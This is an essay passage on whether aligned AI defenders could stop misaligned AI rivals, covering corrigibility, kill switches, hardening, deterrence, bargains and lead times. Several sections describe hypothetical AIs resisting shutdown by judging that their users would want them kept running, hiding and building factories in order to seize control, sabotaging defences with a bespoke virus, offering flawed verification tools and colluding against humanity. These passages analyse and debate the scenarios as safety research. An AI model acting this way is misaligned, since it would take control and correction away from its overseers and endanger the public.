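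The limits on defenders look less strict than Barten and Martin suggest when a government wants to act. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malicious code from hundreds of American computers without asking their owners. Attackers had installed it through flaws in Microsoft's email software. So the police can sometimes repair private machines as well as pursue attackers. But the operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, which would be far too late against an AI that can break into a company overnight. Governments would therefore have to decide in advance what a defensive AI may do in an emergency. Barten and Martin warn that more permissive rules could endanger people or make their lives worse.

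### Waiting for approval

An aligned AI may have to defer to people even when the law would let it act. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility is valuable because people might discover that a system they trusted is misaligned, but it could disadvantage an aligned AI against rivals that act without asking permission.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued in an exchange under Christiano's post that an AI which defers to its users when they are mistaken will do much worse than one that understands their goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. He thought this was especially true when unaligned systems could exploit the mistakes. For example, a government might insist on spending its whole budget on missile defence while a rival prepared to attack with a disease. A corrigible AI could object,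 but would then have to comply.

Dai thought this undermined the strategy-stealing assumption. If users can't understand a rival's complicated strategy, they can't knowingly approve a copy of it, so an AI that takes only steps its users understand can't match the rival.

Christiano replied that following people's short-term preferences means something more like making money for the user and ensuring that the user stays in control of it than carrying out narrow instructions, such as starting a car company because cars are profitable. The user doesn't need to know which resources will be useful. The preferences that count are "preferences-on-reflection", roughly what the user would want if they understood the situation better.

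Dai objected that Christiano seemed to use a narrow idea of preferences when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and a much broader one when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow methods Dai had in mind were steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter one, so it could value resources as accurately as an unaligned system does. Dai came to think that Christiano meant an AI whose plans people could evaluate with help from other AI systems, without fully understanding them.

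The broader idea reduces the handicap but makes human control less certain. Dai asked what would happen if someone pressed the off switch and the AI concluded that, on reflection, this person would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might sometimes, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible, but added that it may be wise to enforce corrigibility anyway, in case something goes wrong. A defender built this way would be at some disadvantage in return for protection against its own errors. The size of that disadvantage is unclear, since the exchange was about designs that nobody had built.

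Human approval also takes time. In a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), a user called finm suggests that speeding up attack and defence equally could still favour attackers if defensive moves have to wait for humans. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps of one minute each, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each response. The defender can respond only three times before the attack is over. If both AI systems become ten times faster, the attack takes three minutes and ends before a person can approve the first response.

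People can avoid most of this delay by approving types of action in advance. Security software already blocks suspicious connections without asking, and a mistake usually does little harm because someone can restore the connection. Few people would want to give the same advance approval for cutting power to a region of 10 million people. Waiting for approval therefore weakens the defender most when an action is drastic and hard to undo, which is also when human judgement is most valuable.

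### What restraint brings in return

A law-abiding AI can openly obtain resources and help that a rogue has to get by theft or deception. Barten and Martin list money, workers, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities among its possible advantages. A defensive AI can rent a data centre under its own name and ask a bank to freeze a suspicious account. A rogue that does the same work secretly faces the attacker's dilemma, because every stolen password or false identity gives somebody another chance to notice.

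This advantage is greatest while the rogue still has to hide. It shrinks if the misaligned system is a successful company's main product, with its own bank accounts and lawyers, as in Critch's Production Web. Such a system could have all the lawful resources that the aligned side has, and also break the law when it expected to get away with it.

Restraint can also win allies. In the earlier example, the aligned side has 10 per cent of all AI power, attackers have 5 per cent and everyone else is neutral. If restraint makes each unit of defence half as effective, the aligned side loses its 2-to-1 advantage and is only evenly matched with the attackers. But if its good behaviour persuades neutral systems with another 10 per cent of the power to join under the same rules, it regains that advantage. These numbers are invented, but a defender that killed bystanders whenever it was convenient would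 surely attract fewer allies.

Ordinary people can also help the defender by disconnecting machines, guarding substations and reporting strange orders for laboratory equipment. They can help less as robots and AI systems take over their jobs, because fewer people will then work where they could notice something suspicious.

Rivals may also have something to lose. The aligned side can threaten to seize a rival's money, refuse to trade with it or destroy its data centres, even though it can't credibly threaten to release a plague. Those threats might be a strong deterrent to an AI that wants to build something over many decades.

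A commentary from LawAI examines this possibility through the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Humans want to switch off a misaligned AI because it uses up resources on goals they don't value, and the AI wants to stop them. Each side fears the other's aggression, so both act as aggressively as they can, although the conflict harms both. The commentary discusses whether laws that apply directly to AI systems could help.

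Some invented payoffs show how a penalty for attacking could keep the peace. If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With a penalty of 3 for attacking, an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth only 2, less than the 3 from staying peaceful. An attack on an aggressive opponent is worth −2, less than the 0 from staying peaceful. Both sides then do better by staying peaceful.

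But somebody has to impose the penalty. If the aligned side holds a tenth of all AI power, its rivals may obey the law only when it suits them. Property and contracts could still give an AI a reason to keep the peace while it depends on others for chips or electricity, but not once it can make everything it needs itself.

### Does the history of war offer reassurance?

Tabarrok argues that such worries exaggerate how much technology changes the balance between attack and defence. He relies partly on the flat graph of death rates in war from 1400 to 2013, a period when armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing power became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but cyberattacks neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

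His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates problems for everyone who uses it.

Tabarrok's later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, adds that defenders adjust their spending. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any effective defence that cost less than $10 billion, so the attack does less damage than those two figures suggest. An aligned AI should be able to adjust in the same way if an effective defence exists and there is time to build it. This does little for a minority that can't afford the defence it needs.

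Several readers rejected the evidence. Ben Stewart pointed out that technology has clearly shifted the balance at times. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. Data on deaths may not reflect such shifts because leaders change their plans in response.

Research on the causes of war makes the death rate even harder to interpret. Scholars have usually thought that war becomes more likely when attack has the advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that changes in military technology and organisation suggest the reverse. If researchers disagree about whether an advantage for attackers leads to more war or less, a flat death rate can't show that the advantage stayed the same.

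Tabarrok's evidence about computers is also from 2023 or earlier. Since then, AI models have learned to take over simulated company networks without human help. This makes past stability weaker evidence about the future, though it doesn't prove that the overall balance has changed, because defenders can use the same models.

A more basic objection is that human victors wanted somewhere to live. The writer gwern argues that states could have built nuclear weapons far more destructive than any they deployed, including bombs designed to leave land radioactive for years. Sane governments had no use for them because they meant to live on the same planet afterwards. The lack of such attacks is therefore better evidence of what people wanted than of what was possible. Fewer than ten countries have ever had this choice, so even this restraint has been tested only a little.

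Cullen O'Keefe makes a similar argument about AI in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*. A misaligned system might poison the atmosphere without having to protect itself from the result. It could also keep its weapons secret, or design weapons that humans can't operate. Tabarrok's explanation for stability would then fail, because the attacker would no longer need to be a defender as well.

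O'Keefe adds that attack doesn't have to keep its advantage for long. Stronger powers have conquered or wiped out many societies, and even if the conqueror was later defeated, that didn't undo the harm. An AI needs only one period in which it is strong enough to take control permanently.

He also sees a worrying trend in the worst wars. Before 1600, no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several in each later century did. One reader suggested that the trend may reflect larger alliances and empires as well as deadlier weapons. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. O'Keefe called this a good point.

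Another reader took the objection about a habitable world further, arguing that people already have weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilisation, and that the only defence so far has been to persuade each other not to use them. The reader concluded that we can learn little from wars between humans about a conflict with an AI. What people have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats might be a better guide, and those cases involve competition for resources more than attack and defence.

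O'Keefe agreed that the calculation changes dramatically if an AI doesn't need a habitable planet, and that relations between species might be the better model in extreme cases. But he thought reasoning about attack and defence was still relevant. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in this scenario only if an AI can get control of them, so it matters whether people can protect the systems that launch them. Humans start out with the weapons, laboratories and power stations, and a misaligned AI would have to take or build what it needs.

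His answer is convincing as long as the AI needs something that people can guard. A launch system has doors, codes and a limited number of operators, and its defenders can make it harder to seize whether or not the attacker cares about the world afterwards. The answer is less useful against an AI that already owns mines and factories, which could ruin the air and soil without taking anything from anyone.

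## Should defenders harden the world or stop rivals first, and would there be time?

*Hardening* means making a target harder to damage, regardless of who attacks it or why. Examples include guarding a missile base so that nobody can seize it, installing air filters, storing food and using verified pump controllers. The alternative is to stop hostile systems before they attack, by shutting them down, threatening them or making a deal with them.

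### Armour or police

Vitalik Buterin wants defenders to do more to protect potential targets ("armor the sheep") and less to stop attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). He complains that discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a single dominant power that watches everybody. Where no such power exists, a country that tried to police the others would frighten them, which is the problem Jervis described. A powerful AI might also take over the policing network and use it against people. Hardening measures such as air filters wouldn't frighten other countries, and a hacker could do little worse than switch them off. Some hardening is riskier, since whoever controls automatic software updates has a way into every machine that receives them.

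Buterin accepts that large-scale hardening depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, so that no single AI controls it everywhere. The attacker must be unable to hack all the local authorities' defences at once, and unable to persuade people that they don't need defending.

For the last of these, he suggests giving people an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and checks what more persuasive systems tell them. A Taiwanese phone app already scans messages for scams and rumours. Kokotajlo asks who would build the advanced version. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the only companies with AI clever enough to see through the leading system have misaligned AI themselves.

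He also thinks armour isn't always possible. Society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be feasible. He would prefer a world so well defended that nobody needed police, but thinks people should decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned. It may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

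Hardening could also prevent a quick defeat but not a slow one. Kokotajlo points out that even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

The comparison with murder fits an aligned minority less well. Police can catch murderers because the police are much stronger than any one murderer, but they usually arrive after the victim is dead. An aligned minority would be weaker than the rivals it was trying to catch, and it would have to stop them before they released a plague.

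*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes another advantage of hardening. If people could reliably stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from a terrorist, a rogue state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Aligning one's own AI does not address those dangers.

### Finding a rival and switching it off

Defenders have to find a hostile AI before they can stop it. The most obvious thing to monitor is computing power, because training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow down dangerous AI. Some of the technology that secures hardware would also help inspectors check that countries comply. He worries most about military projects, whose owners will push hard for exemptions.

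Such a treaty would need frequent revision. If inspectors visited every site with more than 10,000 chips, and better methods halved the number needed for the same work each year, 1,250 chips would be enough after three years. Inspectors can also count chips much more easily than they can tell whether an AI is aligned, so a misaligned system might run in a licensed data centre that passes every inspection.

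Somebody then has to switch the system off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building these switches, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The Hugging Face attack suggests that even noticing the problem can take too long. OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days", according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

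A system that had copied itself around the world would be much harder to stop. Vox points out that models already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, did a preliminary analysis of three emergency measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice, with effects worldwide. Each has an obvious drawback for a defender that cares about people.

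- A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area, including the power grids that people rely on.
- A global internet shutdown would disrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, as well as the aligned systems' own communications.
- Specialised AI tools could fight the rogue with less damage, but only if they worked as intended and stayed under control.

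Policing therefore works best on systems before they spread, which is also when the legal limits on acting against a mere suspect are strictest.

### A rival that hides

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that a rival could avoid all this by expanding where nobody is looking. It could set up robot factories that build more factories, underground or even away from Earth if necessary. It could then use them to make itself more intelligent, and strike once it had a weapon good enough to win. Herd mainly worries about people who give such orders to an obedient AI, but a misaligned system could follow the same plan without orders.

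The danger from the hidden rival depends on how fast everyone else's industry grows in the meantime. Suppose the rival starts with a thousandth of the aligned side's industry and doubles it twice a year. If the aligned side's industry doubles every 20 years, roughly as the world economy does now, the rival catches up in about five years. If the aligned side's industry doubles once a year, catching up takes about ten. If both sides grow equally fast, the rival never catches up. But Herd expects decent people to be reluctant to turn the world over to military production, so the most ruthless side would probably start first.

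Rivals also find it harder to hide as they grow, because large factories need materials and give off heat. A factory on Earth a thousandth the size of human industry would probably be visible to anyone looking for it, though one in a distant part of the solar system might not be.

The risk also grows with the number of rivals. If each of five powerful AIs had a 1 per cent chance of striking first in any year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5 per cent. With a hundred, it would be about 63 per cent. Herd thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under the control of a few governments, but not indefinitely.

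The first group with a powerful AI could stop anyone else from building one, which writers on AI safety call a *pivotal act*. Herd expects this would mean hacking into rival projects to sabotage them, then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. He warns that a weak attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. A reader objected that if the first attacker is likely to win, a pivotal act can't be so difficult, since it is also a first attack. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make both possible. He fears that better people will hold back and let worse people move first.

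Even after a successful pivotal act, new rivals could appear anywhere with enough chips, so the defender would have to keep watching everyone and stop whatever it disapproved of. It would in effect rule the world. Buterin thinks this could easily make people less safe, because they would have no defence if the ruling AI later became misaligned.

Kokotajlo also worries about a single dominant AI. He wants countries to govern the technology together, through an authority that dominates the world only in the loose sense that the UN Security Council does. He thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defence. Another reader, Noah Weinberger, doubts that the Security Council could produce a binding treaty, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Herd puts some hope in a loose coalition of AI systems and their owners that would watch for new rivals, perhaps using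 encryption to protect people's privacy.

Stopping rivals first is mostly an option for the side with more power. Aligned systems with a tenth of all AI power could hardly disable rivals with nine times as much, and trying might provoke the attack they wanted to prevent.

### Punishing attacks

A weaker side can still try to deter its rivals. In the basic case, the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from attacking. If an attack would gain the rival 10 units and the defender has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it, the penalty must be more than 50 units.

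Detection here includes identifying the attacker. If the defender notices 50 per cent of attacks but identifies the right attacker in only 40 per cent of those cases, the chance of punishment is 20 per cent.

The condition assumes that someone can punish the attacker even if the attack succeeds. Nobody could do that after a complete takeover, so the penalty applies only to failed attacks. Suppose a rival values total control at 100 and its present position at 10, and knows that it will lose everything if an attack fails. The expected value of attacking is 100 multiplied by the chance of success, so the rival attacks whenever that chance is above 10 per cent. If half of failed attacks go unpunished, it attacks when the chance is above about 5 per cent.

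If a rival values losing at 0, winning at 100 and its present position at 90, it wouldn't attack unless it was more than 90 per cent sure of winning. An AI that already has most of what it wants is therefore easier to deter than one that has little to lose.

### Mutual sabotage

A threat to sabotage an AI project while it is still under way avoids the problem of punishing a winner. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others would threaten to disable its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They describe it as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggest how to keep it stable, but say they aren't advocating such attacks.

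*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or "model poisoning" (corrupting a model so that it behaves badly) to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Ideally the threat alone would make countries avoid provocative projects. This would be stable only if each country could see what the others were doing and sabotage it. Countries could deliberately increase both abilities.

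AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing what rivals are doing is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method. A country could underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and bomb a harmless project. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely, and that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

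*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further objections to deterrence. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who doesn't. It would probably also be temporary, because better chips and methods would keep making dangerous AI easier to build. If it did last several years, it might make misalignment more likely. Countries would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed everyone else, which could encourage the systems to seek power. The paper accepts that an AI race without deterrence would also risk escalation.

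*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the original argument. That argument was that superpowers will want to sabotage a rival's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, because none would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The right measures might turn that impulse into stable deterrence. It is plausible that governments will consider sabotage, but much less certain that they can make deterrence stable, and nobody can test that safely.

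Mutual sabotage also conflicts with hardening, because the threat works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. If every country followed this advice, each would have less to fear from sabotage, but none could easily stop another from building a misaligned system.

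The threat of sabotage is useful mainly before such a system exists. Afterwards, it might have copies outside the data centre that a government was threatening to destroy. It might even be running the cyberattacks for its own government.

### Bargains with a rival

People could also try to make peace more attractive. In the earlier example, a rival that valued its position at 10 would attack if its chance of success was above 10 per cent. If a bargain raised that value to 40, and the rival would lose everything after a failed attack, it would attack only if its chance of success was above 40 per cent.

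Suppose three misaligned AIs could overthrow humanity and share the future equally. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a reader called GideonF suggested that one of them might do better by bargaining with humans. It would use humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for 80 per cent of the future.

Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that ordinary humans can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they can't enforce it or check that the AI will keep it. He said that if they asked the AI for tools to check its promises, it would supply tools with flaws they couldn't find. Aligned AI systems might partly solve this problem by inspecting the tools and enforcing the deal for them. These systems would do this best if they were about as capable as the other AI.

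Tom Davidson was more hopeful. People can use courts and contracts that they intend to keep using afterwards, whereas AIs that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have good reason to distrust each other. He compared these AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. People might also not need to offer an AI much. If it benefits less from each extra unit of resources, a small share could give it most of what it wants, and a few people could offer that without waiting for the whole world to agree.

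Lukas Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if humanity could save itself by promising AIs a large share of all future resources, he thought there was a less than 50 per cent chance that it would make that promise. A few individuals also can't give an AI legal rights that later governments won't take away. They might be able to give it a large amount of bitcoin, but that would satisfy only an AI with modest aims.

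### Is six months too far behind?

All these measures need time to set up, and the aligned systems may start late. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because the stronger system could think of an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of making one to delay a company by more than three months.

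Davidson replied that a delay of six months "seems fine", because rolling out broad physical infrastructure takes years, and an AI takeover does too. He concluded that the world would be much safer if even one company solved alignment, and that this was a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

To see where they differ, suppose the rival starts preparing its attack as soon as it is capable of one, and the aligned side starts building its defences when it reaches the same level of capability.

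| Time the attack takes to prepare | Time left for defence if three months behind | Time left for defence if six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 1 year | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 years | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months |

Whether the lag is three months or six hardly matters if the attack takes three years to prepare, but it is decisive if the attack takes four months. Esvelt thought that screening every DNA-making machine would take two years, which would be soon enough only in the last row of the table.

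*AI 2027* itself gives Davidson some support, because the attack comes about two and a half years after the company mistakenly decides that its AI is aligned. But six months could be enough for the AI to win the government's trust and most of the customers. If it then absorbed or ruined its competitors, as Kokotajlo imagines, the aligned side might have no factories left to build defences with.

Davidson's argument therefore applies better to a rival that has to build an army than to one that can win through politics. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress in AI would leave more room for defence, and Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years than in three.

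### What today's gaps show

Evidence on how far followers trail leaders mostly concerns tests and release dates.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matching Anthropic's April version of Mythos Preview on the simulated network The Last Ones, in 2026 | About a month |
| Release of three companies' models that had begun to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in 2025 | Within three months |
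| Open-weight models matching the best models at hacking, as forecast by Peter Haigh of the NCSC | Four to six months |

By these measures, the main companies are close enough to meet Kokotajlo's three-month standard, and even freely available models might be within six months. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models could handle doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks about two thirds as long as the leader's, and a model six months behind could handle tasks about two fifths as long.

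But models released a short time apart can differ completely on a particular task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. Release dates can also understate a lead, because a company may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

Having more capable AI does not guarantee better defence. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to the best model, but they found far more flaws than were recorded as fixed. Defenders can also stay protected without the best AI. A waterworks that has already fitted a verified pump controller keeps that protection even if its owner's AI falls a year behind.

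The gaps could also change once AI does most AI research. If progress became ten times faster, six months would contain as much progress as five years do now. Safety trials and the construction of power stations wouldn't automatically speed up as much. A six-month gap could therefore represent far more research than it does now, but still little construction.

This favours hardening that doesn't require an aligned superintelligence, such as air filters, DNA screening and manual controls for water pumps. People can start work on these before any AI is in the lead.

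### Who would build the defences?

The more advanced defences would have to come from AI, and misaligned systems might withhold or sabotage them. Demski feared this about engineered disease. Davidson's test for this was to compare the AI's proposals with a list from human experts.

Davidson also suggested that the company could use what the comparison revealed to train the AI not to hold back, which might remove some of its misalignment. He hoped the lesson would carry over to other work, but admitted that this was unclear and that the company probably wouldn't put in so much effort.

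Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could convince the others, and compared them to people today who don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. Those people could list reforms for OpenAI, and he thought it quite plausible that the company was doing none of the ten best. But nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that OpenAI should adopt those reforms.

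Finnveden thought the comparison was wrong about who holds the power. A few campaigners can't make OpenAI change, but most of society and the US government together probably could. If all of a company's employees wanted the defences, they would have that kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that a company where everyone distrusted the AI would be different. He had imagined one where a few junior employees had doubts, but the leaders trusted the AI and worried instead about competitors and terrorists.

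Whether the leaders trust the AI seems to matter most. Davidson's test can work if they want to run it and will pause the AI if it fails. Suspicion among people without the authority to test or pause the AI does little.

Sabotaged defences may be harder to notice than missing ones. A reader called Viliam suggested that an AI could create a deadly virus alongside filtering technology that stopped every virus except that one. This would be difficult with an ordinary filter, which catches particles largely by their size. It seems more plausible with a drug or an immune treatment, which might pass tests against a hundred known diseases and still be designed to fail against another.

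### If alignment fails everywhere together

Having several AI companies would help prevent sabotage only if their systems didn't cooperate in it. Finnveden thinks that if several superintelligent systems are all misaligned, they are likely to join forces against humanity and divide the spoils, even if they have completely different histories. He suggests that a government could use AI from several companies to run different military units. That might make collusion harder, but he doubts that people could remove every opportunity for it as AI systems became increasingly superhuman.

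Davidson asked why the AIs would all side with each other, since a single system that preferred to cooperate with people could report the rest. Finnveden replied that people might eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson thought the evidence might sometimes be simple, such as a record of a system trying to copy itself outside its company, or an experiment showing that it knew an answer and hid it. But he accepted that a clever group of AIs might choose a plan too complicated for an informer to explain.

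An informer is most useful if it is aligned, which may be less likely if it was trained like the AIs it informs on. Demski observed that even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would be using similar methods and data. Text written by one AI can also end up in another's training data and make the second behave like the first.

If companies rely on the same alignment method, the chance that at least one produces an aligned AI could be much lower. Suppose there are ten companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same method and it works either for everyone or for nobody, the chance is only 10 per cent. In an intermediate case, there is a 20 per cent chance that the common method can work at all, and if it can, each company has an independent 50 per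 cent chance of applying it properly. Each company still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20 per cent.

If AI systems tend to fail together, a world with a few aligned AIs among many misaligned ones is less likely than it looks, because in most outcomes either all of them are aligned or none are. The evidence so far is mixed. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post noted in 2025 that xAI's Grok had serious alignment problems that the Chinese model DeepSeek didn't share. A year later, Rep. Lieu's office could point to incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic as signs that AI models were breaking free from their controls.
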